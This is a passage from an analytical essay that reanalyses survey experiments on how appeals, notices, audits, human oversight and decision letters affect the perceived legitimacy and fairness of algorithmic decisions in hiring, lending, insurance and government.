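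The rating itself is also open to interpretation. *Humans versus machines* likewise left "fair" and "acceptable" undefined, but asked about each separately, since someone might find a system unfair and still accept it for its efficiency. A single question about legitimacy can't reveal this difference. Waldman and Martin acknowledge that their respondents may have understood "legitimate" in different ways, and say they chose their sample size to ease this concern. A larger sample gives a more precise average, but respondents would still understand the word differently. Suppose half of them took "legitimate" to mean lawful and the other half took it to mean right. If an appeal convinced only the first half that a refusal was legitimate, the average would rise in a survey of 500 people or 50,000, and neither survey would show that the two halves had answered different questions.

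## How an appeal compares with notice, impact assessment, audit and human oversight

Uncertainty about what respondents meant by "legitimate" matters less when the same people rate several safeguards, because each respondent presumably applied the same meaning to stories with an appeal and stories with an audit. An insurer that can afford only one safeguard, or a legislature deciding which one to require, needs this kind of comparison, and Martin and Waldman's surveys provide it. An appeal did best in the two surveys where the choice of safeguard made a clear difference. How each safeguard compares with mentioning no safeguard is much less certain, and researchers have reached conflicting results about human oversight.

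### Five safeguards in the same survey

The table shows how many points higher or lower each safeguard scored than notice. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

| Stories give the decision and | Appeal | Audit | Human oversight | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | +4.54 | −3.01 | −6.49 | −6.58 |
| the outcome | +8.33 | +2.96 | −0.44* | −4.61 |
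| a ground | +1.10* | +1.40* | −2.78* | −1.83* |
| the outcome and a ground | +1.65* | +2.15* | +0.28* | −2.02* |

In the top row, an appeal scored about 11 points higher than human oversight or an impact assessment, and 7.55 points higher than an audit. When the stories also gave the outcome, the appeal's lead over notice almost doubled. The audit went from scoring slightly lower than notice to slightly higher, human oversight became indistinguishable from notice, and the impact assessment still scored lower than notice.

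In the bottom two rows, where some programs used race or the day of the week, no safeguard differed significantly from notice. An appeal could still have added up to about 4 points there, since the published p-values imply a margin of error of about 3 points either way. But it almost certainly didn't add the 8.33 points it added when the stories gave only the outcome.

The audit scored slightly higher than the appeal in those two rows, but the difference is small enough to be chance. An audit for bias is a more obvious response to the use of race than a review board is, so one might have expected it to help more. Some respondents may have concluded that the auditor wasn't doing its job, since they had just read that the program used race.

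The ranking also depends on how the safeguards were described. Respondents read that an outside firm audited the system every year to ensure that its decisions were not biased. For the impact assessment, they read only that the organisation "did an impact assessment on the automated system", not what it had assessed, found or changed. The stories with human oversight mentioned a professional but not whether this person could reverse a decision. A published assessment that had led the insurer to remove a harmful feature might have scored much better.

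Martin and Waldman say the appeal succeeded because it was the most robust safeguard they tested. Another possible explanation is that it was the only one the person in the story could use herself. The policyholder can write to a review board, but she can't ask the auditor to look at her claim. The surveys can't separate these explanations because they included no weak appeal and no strong safeguard that works without the person's involvement.

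### Comparing the safeguards with saying nothing

Notice has no column in the table because it is the reference level, so its own effect can be seen only by comparing surveys. Martin and Waldman predicted that any safeguard would do better than none, but they tested this with regressions that compare the other safeguards with notice. They conclude that notice and impact assessments either have no effect or reduce legitimacy. The regressions can't support that conclusion for notice.

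The published figures are enough to estimate how each safeguard compares with silence. Let *n* be the average rating for notice in the survey whose stories gave only the decision. If each safeguard appeared in a fifth of the stories, then:

18.58 = n + (4.54 − 3.01 − 6.49 − 6.58) / 5

This gives *n* = 20.89 for notice and 20.89 + 4.54 = 25.43 for an appeal. The same method gives the averages for the other safeguards and surveys.

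| Safeguard in the story | Decision only | With the outcome | With a ground | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 25.5 | 14.1 | −14.1 | −20.7 |
| Appeal | 25.4 | 26.3 | −9.9 | −8.6 |
| Audit | 17.9 | 21.0 | −9.6 | −8.1 |
| Notice | 20.9 | 18.0 | −11.0 | −10.3 |
| Human oversight | 14.4 | 17.6 | −13.7 | −10.0 |
| Impact assessment | 14.3 | 13.4 | −12.8 | −12.3 |

When the stories gave only the decision, those that mentioned an appeal did about as well as those that mentioned no safeguard, and the other safeguards did 5 to 11 points worse. Leaving the stories about removed videos out of both surveys, as the regressions seem to do, gives 26.65 for an appeal and 27.75 for no safeguard, which leads to the same conclusion.

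Among the other safeguards, notice scored 3 to 10 points above silence in all three surveys, and only the impact assessment ever scored below silence, by less than a point. So the surveys don't show that mentioning a safeguard generally makes a decision seem less legitimate. As before, part of any change between surveys may come from the change of respondents.

Comparing types of decision is less vulnerable to this problem. A group of respondents that tends to give high ratings should do so for both playlists and insurance claims, so the difference between the two should stay about the same. The next table shows how much lower respondents rated hiring and insurance than ads and music.

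| Stories give the decision and | Penalty without safeguards | Penalty with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 47.20 | 28.25 | 18.95 |
| the outcome | 10.62 | 6.51 | 4.11 |
| a ground | 46.59 | 39.34 | 7.25 |
| the outcome and a ground | 23.30 | 19.06 | 4.24 |

The penalty for pivotal decisions was smaller in every survey with safeguards. In the top row, nearly all of the change came from ads and music. Their average fell from 51.35 without safeguards to about 33.9 with them, while the average for hiring and insurance rose slightly, from 4.15 to about 5.7. The other reductions are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but all four go in the same direction.

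Mentioning a safeguard might lower ratings by alerting people to risks they hadn't considered, but this is a conjecture because the surveys didn't ask respondents to explain their answers. Most people don't worry about how an app chooses songs, but they may start to wonder what could go wrong if they read that the company has hired a professional to oversee the choice. People already worry about programs that decide who gets a job, so reading about oversight there gives them less new cause for concern and may even reassure them.

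Respondents may also have suspected the company's motives, a possibility Martin and Waldman raise when they discuss Edelman's work on symbolic compliance. If people think a company adopted a procedure to protect itself, it may not make the company's decisions seem more legitimate. Customers can easily see an impact assessment this way, since the company assesses its own system. But such suspicion doesn't explain why the drop was so concentrated in ads and music, where a company would seem to have less to protect itself from. Martin and Waldman call the low ratings for oversight, audits and impact assessments surprising and don't test an explanation.

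### Human oversight of government decisions

Waldman and Martin's study of government decisions gives a much more favourable result for human oversight. None of its scenarios included an appeal, so it can't show whether oversight or an appeal does better. In one survey, 294 people rated decisions by a program, and in another, 305 people rated decisions by a group of humans. The decisions concerned pothole repairs, school funding, police patrols, health services under Medicare or Medicaid, and parole.

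In each story about a program, the organisation notified citizens that a program made the decision, hired a professional to oversee it, or did "not notify citizens or provide oversight". The stories also stated how often the decisions were wrong, from 10% to 50% of the time, and whether the data came from people's online browsing or had been gathered for the purpose.

Compared with notice, oversight raised ratings by 11.08 points, and an explicit statement that the organisation provided neither lowered them by 23.02 points. Each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered ratings by 10.80 points, so respondents valued replacing notice with oversight about as much as reducing the error rate from, say, 30% to 20%.

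Decisions by a program under human oversight averaged 8.94, about 18 points higher than decisions by humans alone. Respondents seem to have preferred a supervised program to an ordinary group of officials, but none of the stories about human decisions mentioned a safeguard, so the difference may be due more to the supervision than to the program.

Waldman and Martin expected oversight to add less legitimacy to important decisions, but they found nearly the opposite when they analysed each type of decision separately. The importance ratings in the table come from a separate group of 400 people.

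| Decision | Importance rating | Effect of oversight compared with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pothole repairs | −8.0 | +2.34 (not significant) |
| School funding | 42.3 | +8.68 |
| Police patrols | 42.4 | +16.77 |
| Parole | 66.2 | +18.98 |
| Medicare or Medicaid services | 66.9 | +12.72 |

The three largest effects concern policing, prison and medical care, though the order isn't perfect, since oversight helped police patrols more than health services. The business surveys showed a similar pattern, with safeguards of all kinds doing relatively better for hiring and insurance than for ads and music.

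### Why the two studies disagree about oversight

The same researchers ran both studies, using the same rating scale and recruiting respondents on the same website. Yet oversight scored 11.08 points higher than notice for government decisions and 6.49 points lower when the business stories gave only the decision.

The choice of reference level explains some of the apparent conflict, but not all of it. Oversight raised the legitimacy of government decisions by 34.10 points (11.08 + 23.02) compared with the explicit statement that there was no notice or oversight. That is about 40 points above the −6.49 from the business survey, but 23 of those points come from changing the reference level. With notice as the reference level in both studies, the difference is 17.57 points, or 11.52 if the comparison uses the business survey that gave outcomes.

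The oversight sentences were very similar. The business stories said that the organisation "hired a professional to oversee the automated decision", and the sample government story has nearly the same wording. Waldman and Martin's list of wordings has "a privacy professional" instead, but a privacy specialist seems unlikely to reassure people much more about parole.

The rest of the story probably had more influence. Respondents in the government study had just read that the program was wrong at least 10% of the time, and sometimes half the time, so an overseer had an obvious job to do. The business stories included no information about errors, so a respondent could reasonably wonder what the professional was for. Waldman and Martin suggest that oversight may reassure people that someone is checking the results. Respondents weren't told whether the government program's error rate applied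 before or after the professional's checks, and they may have assumed that the checks would lower it.

The surveys also compared oversight with different alternatives. In the government survey, where oversight was the strongest safeguard, a third of the stories said outright that the organisation provided nothing. In the business surveys, respondents might read about a hired professional in one story and an outside auditor or a review board in the next, which may have made the professional look weak by comparison.

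People may also expect more supervision from a government than from a company, because they can't go elsewhere for a decision such as parole. Waldman and Martin note that companies and governments draw their legitimacy from different sources, so the same safeguard may have different effects for each. But the sector and the importance of the decision both changed between the studies, so their effects are hard to separate.

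The importance of the decisions probably can't resolve the conflict on its own. Suppose oversight added 11 points to ratings of hiring and insurance decisions, as it did on average for government ones. For the overall effect to be −6.49, it would have had to lower ratings of ads and music by about 24 points compared with notice. It seems unlikely that one sentence about a supervisor would have so large an effect. An experiment that varied the sector, the error rate and the list of safeguards separately could show how much each contributes.

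### A rejected loan, with and without an appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested an appeal and human oversight in the same experiment. They told 267 online participants that a bank had rejected Kim's application for a loan, which was either to buy a house or to go on holiday. The researchers varied the following features at random.

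| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | None; how each factor affected the decision and what would have changed the result |
| Human oversight | None, because the process is fully automated; a bank employee checks the decision if the system's confidence is low |
| Appeal | None, because of time constraints; Kim can object and add information, and the original system reassesses the application; a human who was not involved before makes a new decision from the original information |

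Each participant read one version and then rated how fair the process was on seven items, from −3 to +3. The possibility of an appeal clearly raised these ratings. It accounted for about 14% of the variation that the other features left unexplained. Oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The two kinds of appeal didn't differ significantly in their effect on the overall rating.

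This is the most direct evidence that an appeal does more than oversight, because Yurrita and colleagues told participants when either was missing. Participants without an appeal read that Kim could not contest the decision, and those without oversight read that the process was fully automated. But telling people they can't appeal may annoy them more than saying nothing would, as stating that there were no safeguards seems to have done in the government study. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a bank would gain by adding an appeal to a letter that didn't previously mention one.

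The rating scale also favoured the appeal to some extent. One of the seven items asked whether the decision could be corrected, which is nearly the same as asking whether there was an appeal. The effect on that item was by far the largest, accounting for 46% of the remaining variation. The appeal also raised the average rating of whether Kim had a voice in the process, from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when Kim could object and −0.65 when a new human would decide. All three averages are negative, so participants generally thought that Kim had little voice even with an appeal.

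The oversight in this experiment was weak. The employee stepped in only when the system was unsure, so Kim's application might have been rejected without anyone looking at it. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people think of a decision maker as either human or not, and that participants still saw a machine deciding because the system made the first assessment. Participants also rated the process as slightly less consistent and slightly more biased when an employee was involved, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

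In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants nevertheless asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version included oversight. Some wanted an employee to handle borderline cases, and others wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with someone. But 47 participants valued the speed of a process without humans. The requests for more human involvement may be compatible with the weak effect of oversight because wanting a person to talk to is different from wanting a supervisor in the background.

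Other evidence also suggests that an appeal matters more than human involvement in the original decision. In the British permit experiment by Horvath, James and colleagues, support depended more on the appeal than on officials' share of the decision. Wang, Harper and Zhu found almost no benefit from staff review. Waldman and Martin found that oversight helped, but they compared it only with notice and with nothing, so their result doesn't contradict this.

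The rest of the ranking has less support. The job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's study also valued human re-review above a bias audit, which agrees with the two business surveys that mentioned no grounds. The low position of impact assessments comes only from Martin and Waldman, whose survey described them in a sentence that gave respondents little reason to value them.

### Notices that give reasons

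Notice is difficult to rank because the amount of information it gives can vary so much. In Martin and Waldman's stories, people given notice learned only that a program had made the decision. Other experiments suggest that people respond well to being informed, especially when they learn something about their own case.

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 American adults how acceptable, fair and efficient they found proposals for using algorithms in government programmes. Each person judged five proposals, which varied at random on nine attributes. Notices, explanations, the option of a hearing and human involvement all made the algorithms more acceptable. The researchers argue that these features all treat people as individuals and give them more agency.

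This is a better result for notice than Martin and Waldman's conclusion would predict. But respondents were judging whether a government should adopt an algorithm, before it had refused anyone. Someone may want the government to announce that it uses an algorithm, yet be no happier with a refusal that comes with such an announcement. The policy area also influenced acceptability and fairness more than any of these features did. The finding supports hearings and notices together, but doesn't show that a hearing is worth more than a notice.

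*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) studied the content of decision letters. Its 4,250 participants matched German adults up to age 69 in age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who had applied for a master's programme. The letters either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

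The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. Some letters gave none, some said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and some stated the general rule. The most detailed letters applied the rule to the mother's own case, telling her either that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home.

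Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, each on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
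| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule, and why it led to this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When the decision letter gave no reasons, participants rated automated decisions about 0.58 points less fair than human ones. The gap was 0.17 points when the letter explained why the rule led to the result, and 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the result. It exceeded 0.47 for all the less specific letters. With either of these individual explanations, the gap almost disappeared for the university application but remained statistically significant for the daycare place.

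Participants also rated an automated decision with individual reasons fairer than a human decision without any. In the study's regression, the automated letter explaining why the rule led to the result scored about 0.64 points higher than the signed letter with no reasons. An authority that replaces its officials with a program could therefore seem fairer than before if it also starts explaining its decisions, at least to people reading about someone else's case.

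These results seem to conflict with the German experiment by Esch, Werner and colleagues, in which explanations made no detectable difference. Those explanations described the system in general, not the particular result, but that accounts for only part of the disagreement, because even the empty reference to regulations helped slightly in Henning and Langenbach's study. Their participants read official letters to other people, whereas Esch and colleagues' participants received results based on their own preferences, and an explanation may help less when the result is disappointing.

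The reasons in the letters were also fairly easy to accept. A daycare centre with no free places can't take another child, and a mother who learns this may find the refusal more acceptable. If the insurer told the policyholder that its program had considered how likely she was to contest a refusal, that reason would also be specific to her case, but it would probably make the refusal seem worse. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that they studied decisions with rather clear criteria, and that results might differ for contested or discretionary decisions.

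An appeal still seems to matter when people are given good reasons for a decision. In the loan experiment, explanations mainly improved ratings of how well the bank had informed Kim, while an appeal improved ratings of the process. Participants thought the process was fairer when Kim could appeal, even if the bank had already explained exactly why it rejected the loan. Yurrita and colleagues had expected the effect of an appeal to depend on whether Kim received an explanation, but the data were about 13 times as likely if the effect did not depend on the explanation as if it did.

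## Whether people value an appeal for the errors it corrects

Participants in the loan experiment may have valued Kim's appeal because it might correct a mistake by the bank. They may also have felt that a bank owes an applicant a hearing whether or not the result changes. If people want an appeal only because programs make mistakes, a company with a very accurate program could drop the appeal and lose little acceptance. But greater accuracy won't make up for losing the appeal if people want it for the standing it gives them.

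### Two explanations and a prediction

Courts usually allow appeals in order to correct errors. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that litigants have information about wrong decisions, and that a right to appeal lets society use it cheaply because the higher court hears only some cases. He was explaining why legal systems have appeals, but a rejected applicant might want one for the same reason. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also describes the ability to contest an important decision as a way to uphold human dignity and autonomy. On that view, an appeal could have value even if it corrected nothing, just as the students studied by Lind, Kanfer and Earley valued having a say even when it came too late to change the decision.

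The two explanations differ in what they predict when a system makes more mistakes. Let *e* be the share of qualified applicants whom a hiring system wrongly rejects, and *s* the share of those rejections that a re-review reverses. If re-review reverses half of them, an appeal rescues 5 in every 100 qualified applicants when *e* is 10%, and 15 in every 100 when *e* is 30%. A simple model of an appeal's value is:

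value = standing + k × e × s

Here *k* is how much a person cares about avoiding a wrongful rejection. As *e* rises from 10% to 30%, the value of an appeal triples if standing doesn't matter to the person, stays the same if only standing matters, and rises by a smaller amount if both matter.

Testing this requires varying the error rate and the appeal separately. The loan experiment gave no error rates. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between judges, bank managers and algorithms with different error rates. On average, respondents preferred humans even when performance was equal, but they were judging decisions about others, and none of the options included an appeal.

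### The hiring experiment

Wang and colleagues designed their experiment with job seekers to fill this gap. They preregistered it, which means that they published their hypotheses and planned analysis before examining the data. The 1,919 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and three quarters said that an AI had evaluated them before. A computer set the six features of every system independently, so an appeal was as likely to accompany a 10% error rate as a 30% one. Each respondent faced eight choices like this one:

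| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | A human, after the AI makes a suggestion |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | Available | Available |
| Human re-review after a rejection | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

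System A makes fewer mistakes, while system B leaves the decision to a human and explains it. The appeal in this experiment is a re-review by a human, so respondents knew that a person would hear it. Wang and colleagues call a human evaluation from the start an opt-out, because it lets the applicant avoid the AI.

The next table shows how much each change raised the probability that respondents chose a system, averaged over all the other features.

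| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of choice |
|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Bias audit | +0.068 |

Respondents chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time. If the effects can be added together, System B's chance of being chosen in the sample choice rises from 0.50 to roughly 0.63, because it gains 0.287 for the human decision and 0.128 for the explanation but loses 0.285 for its extra errors.

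An appeal mattered a little more than half as much as putting a human in charge of the decision. In the British permit experiment, by contrast, removing the appeal reduced support for a system far more than any change in officials' share of the decision increased it. In the loan experiment, an employee's oversight had no detectable effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loan experiment differed because it described a supervisor, not a decision maker, and didn't force a choice. That doesn't explain the permit result, since the permit experiment described human decision makers and forced a choice. Job seekers may care more about who judges them than most Britons care about who processes a stranger's visa.

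The size of the appeal's effect also depends on an idealised description. Respondents read that re-review was available, but not how long it would take, what they would have to do or how often appeals succeeded. A real applicant who has to write a letter and wait two months may value the appeal less.

### Why a non-significant result would not have been enough

To test the prediction about errors, Wang and colleagues estimated how much an appeal's effect changes as the error rate rises from 10% to 30% (an interaction). A statistically non-significant interaction would not have shown that the effect stays the same, because such a result can also occur when the sample is too small or too variable to detect a meaningful difference reliably (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). Researchers often ignore this possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*,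 counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

Equivalence testing assumes that a change is large enough to matter unless the data contradict this. The researcher decides how small a change has to be to count as negligible, and Wang and colleagues set this bound at 0.05 in either direction. They then ran two tests for each feature, one assuming that the true change is +0.05 or more and the other that it is −0.05 or less. If the data contradict both assumptions, the researcher can conclude that any change is smaller than 0.05. Each test allows a 5% risk of error, so the procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two bounds.

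The estimated change for the appeal was +0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.020 to 0.022, which implies a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate) of about 0.013. The estimate is nearly four standard errors from each equivalence bound, and the tests require only about 1.6.

With a ninth as many respondents, about 213, the same estimate would have had an interval three times as wide, from roughly −0.06 to 0.06. That result would also have been non-significant, but the data would have been consistent with a 0.06 rise in the appeal's value. The method distinguishes such a result, which Lakens calls undetermined, from the one the larger study found.

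### What happened as errors became more common

The table gives the result for each feature. "Human decides" combines the two versions in which a person makes the decision.

| Feature | Average effect | Change as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% interval | Within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
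| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human decides | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with a stricter bound of ±0.03. Wang and colleagues treat the appeal as the clearest test because it is the feature that lets a rejected applicant get a mistake reversed. A bias audit measures how errors are distributed across groups, so there is less reason to expect its value to depend on the overall error rate.

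The bound of 0.05 was a judgment, and it is a stricter test for some features than for others. If an appeal's whole value came from correcting errors and rose in proportion to them, its effect would have been about 0.078 at a 10% error rate and 0.234 at 30%. That rise of 0.156 is the same as the appeal's average effect. The interval for the actual rise reaches only 0.022, so on this simple model error correction probably accounts for no more than a seventh of the appeal's value (0.022 / 0.156 = 14%). With a rise of 0.05, the share could have been almost a third. For the bias audit, the same calculation gives an upper limit of nearly half (0.032 / 0.068 = 47%), so the evidence that its value is unrelated to errors is much weaker, even though it passed the same test.

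The appeal's value at the lowest error rate is also hard to explain by error correction alone. Among systems that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, an appeal raised the probability that respondents chose a system by 0.150. Each percentage point of errors lowered that probability by about 0.014, so cutting the error rate from 10% to zero would have raised it by about 0.143 if the trend had held. Respondents seem to have valued an appeal about as much as eliminating wrongful rejections, which is the most that even a perfect re-review could achieve. The comparison is rough, because no system had an error rate below 10%, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the effects as exchange rates between features.

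The advantage of having a human decide, by contrast, hardly changed between error rates of 10% (0.285) and 20% (0.289), then fell to 0.239 at 30%. If people wanted a human in order to catch the AI's mistakes, this advantage should have grown with the error rate. But the drop appears only at the highest error rate, and it is not statistically significant in a logit model, a common alternative that works with odds instead of probabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore don't conclude that people care less about human involvement when systems make more mistakes.

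They also compared the two ways of involving a human. When the AI only makes suggestions, a person can see the applications it would reject, but a person who decides after AI screening sees only those that passed. Respondents preferred the first arrangement by 0.030, and that preference did not detectably grow with the error rate (+0.005). This result adds little to the case against error correction as the explanation, because the 95% interval for the change (−0.026 to 0.036) allows the preference to almost disappear or double as the error rate rises.

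### Appeals and human involvement together

Wang and colleagues expected an appeal to be worth more when a human had already taken part in the decision, reasoning that a hearing means more if someone with authority can act on it. In their main analysis, it was worth 0.025 more (95% interval 0.004 to 0.047), but the difference was no longer significant in a logit model (p = 0.31).

Suppose, for example, that an appeal doubles the odds that respondents will choose any system. If they would otherwise choose a system 25% of the time, its odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3 and its share rises to 40%, a gain of 15 points. A system that they would choose 50% of the time rises to 67%, a gain of 17 points. The appeal doubles the odds in both cases, but it adds more percentage points for the system that started nearer 50%. In this experiment, systems with a human decision maker did start nearer 50%, while those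 in which the AI decided alone were chosen only 32% of the time. The reported difference is about the size that measuring in percentage points would produce by itself, so it is not good evidence that appeals and human decisions reinforce each other. The opt-out did not gain at all from human involvement, although Wang and colleagues had also expected it to.

The main result about errors doesn't have this weakness, because the interaction between the appeal and the error rate is close to zero under logit as well (p = 0.87).

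### A similar result for explanations

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked a comparable question about explanations in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In one of their studies, 261 Americans rated how important it was that an AI could explain its decisions when its accuracy was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. The uses included hiring and reviewing insurance claims. People rated explanations slightly less important for more accurate systems, as we would expect if they value explanations for helping to correct errors, but the average never fell below 3.72 on a five-point scale. The format may partly explain the small decline, since each person rated all four accuracy levels for the same use, on separate sliders, and may have felt that the answers ought to differ.

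When Nussberger and colleagues made people choose between explanations and accuracy, they mostly favored accuracy, especially when the stakes were high. So people can value a feature just as much when accuracy improves, yet still prefer accuracy when they can't have both. Job seekers likewise valued the appeal at every error rate, but cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% affected their choices almost twice as much as the appeal did.

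### Other reasons the value might not rise

The result counts against the simple version of error correction, in which people expect re-review to work equally well in every system. But someone who reads that an employer wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants may doubt that its re-review is any better. Suppose she expects re-review to reverse 60% of wrongful rejections when the error rate is 10%, but only 20% when it is 30%. She then expects it to rescue 6 in every 100 qualified applicants in both cases, so the appeal's value would stay flat even if she cared only about errors. This could explain the whole result only if lost confidence cancelled the extra errors almost exactly, which would be something of a coincidence. The experiment can't rule it out, because it gave respondents no information about how well the re-review worked.

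Respondents may also have taken the appeal as a sign of a good employer. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, warn that when people learn one feature of a hypothetical case, they revise their beliefs about its other features. For example, calling a country a democracy changes where people think it is. A job seeker might suppose that a company willing to recheck its rejections makes fewer mistakes than the stated 10% or 30%. The appeal would then attract her because she took it as a sign of accuracy. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, point out that standard conjoint experiments can't measure these inferences, because the researcher randomises all the attributes at once.

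Self-interest, rather than concern about errors or respect, may also explain why people value an appeal. The error rate covers only qualified applicants, but anyone the system rejects can ask for re-review. An applicant who isn't sure she is qualified may want a second chance at the job, including the chance that a lenient reviewer will accept her even though the AI was right to reject her. That second chance needn't become more attractive as wrongful rejections increase.

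The respondents may not have thought about any of this. Their pay implies that they spent about five minutes on the whole survey, including eight choices and an acceptability rating for all sixteen systems. People in a hurry might treat each row of the table as a plus or a minus and pick the system with the better total. They would then give an appeal the same weight at every error rate, even if they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes. Such a tally would also produce the near-zero changes for the opt-out, the explanation and the audit. Respondents did notice the error rate, which strongly affected their choices and which 92% correctly recalled had varied. But they could have noticed it without taking the extra effort to work out what it implied for the value of an appeal.

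### Error rates, rejections and legitimacy

Wang and colleagues note that their finding seems to conflict with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, which found that fair procedure matters most to people who receive bad outcomes. The two findings are compatible, because a high error rate describes a system and nobody in the hiring experiment was rejected. A job seeker might value an appeal equally in a careful system and a careless one while choosing where to apply, but far more once either one rejects her. Martin and Waldman's surveys varied the outcome instead of the error rate, and there an appeal helped almost only when the decision went against the person. The hiring experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the policyholder whose claim was refused will feel about her review board.

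The survey also measured which systems people preferred, and people can prefer a system without considering it legitimate. Its one question about legitimacy was whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way. The question didn't refer to a particular system, so we can't tell from the answers whether an appeal made any system seem more legitimate. The acceptability ratings are a closer measure of legitimacy, and the features ranked in much the same order by rating as by choice (a rank correlation of 0.89). But a person can find a system acceptable only because every other employer uses something worse.

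### Telling dignity, control and distrust apart

Even if error correction explains little of an appeal's value, standing is only one of the remaining explanations. Wang and colleagues also list dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems, and people may want some control over what happens to them. Any of these could lead people to value an appeal as much when errors are rare as when they are common.

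A better experiment would first tell respondents that a system had rejected them, then ask how legitimate the rejection was. It would include systems with almost no errors, because an appeal that only corrects mistakes should be nearly worthless there. It would also give only some respondents information about the appeal, such as how often re-review changes the result. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen 2018) proposes varying information in this way to study a possible mechanism.

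Suppose that in a hypothetical study, an appeal raises legitimacy by 15 points among people told nothing about its success rate, but by only 9 points among people told that re-review has never changed a result. Those 9 points can't come from hope of winning. The 6-point difference may reflect that hope, but this design alone can't show how much, because people may also see an employer that offers a useless appeal as cynical.

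Further variations would help explain the 9 points. The table pairs each explanation with a comparison that keeps the stated success rate the same.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | A reviewer reads the applicant's statement and answers it, or rechecks the file without contacting her | The personal answer raises legitimacy |
| Control | The applicant decides whether to have a re-review, or every rejection gets one automatically | The choice raises legitimacy |
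| Distrust | An outside body with power over the employer already checks its rejections, or nobody does | An appeal adds less when the outside body exists |

None of these comparisons perfectly isolates one feeling. An applicant who can submit a statement gains some control as well as respect, and an automatic re-review may seem more considerate than one she has to request. Researchers would need to ask respondents directly whether they felt respected, in control or suspicious, to check that each change affected the feeling it was meant to affect. They would also need to vary who conducts the re-review, because every appeal in the hiring experiment went to a human, and a person may convey respect in a way that a second program can't.

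## Whether the reviewer has to be human

Humans handled every re-review in the hiring experiment, and most people who read about Martin and Waldman's "review board" probably pictured human members. In this kind of appeal, someone looks at the decision again, the person affected may get to explain her side, and a human gives her the answer. If the policyholder mainly wants a second look or a chance to explain, a program might be able to provide both for less money than a human reviewer.

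The loan experiment came closest to separating these elements, but its two appeals differed in both who reviewed Kim's application and whether Kim could add information.

| | Kim can add information | Original information only |
|---|---|---|
| The program reviews | Tested | Not tested |
| A new human reviews | Tested by nobody | Tested |

Participants rated the two versions about equally fair. One let Kim add information and the other had an employee review the decision, so these two features may add about the same amount to perceived fairness. That amount could be nothing or a great deal, so we can't conclude from the ratings that a human reviewer makes no difference. An appeal to an employee who also listened to Kim might have been rated much fairer than either version.

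### How a review works and how long it takes

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and her co-authors asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who conducted the review, how they conducted it and how long it took. The method and speed of the review affected people's choices more than who the reviewer was.

As in the permit experiment, the ranking depends on the options that the researchers offered. Researchers often calculate an attribute's weight by dividing the gap in attractiveness between its best and worst options by the sum of those gaps for all attributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 2 points for the reviewer, 3 for the manner of review, and 3 for speed, where the options range from an answer in a day to an answer in six months. The reviewer's weight is then 2 / (2 + 3 + 3), or 25%, and speed's is 37.5%. If the longest wait were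 only a week, the gap for speed might be just 1 point. The reviewer's weight would then rise to 33% and speed's would fall to 17%, although nobody had changed their mind about human reviewers. So people may care more about the manner and speed of a review and still care a good deal about who conducts it.

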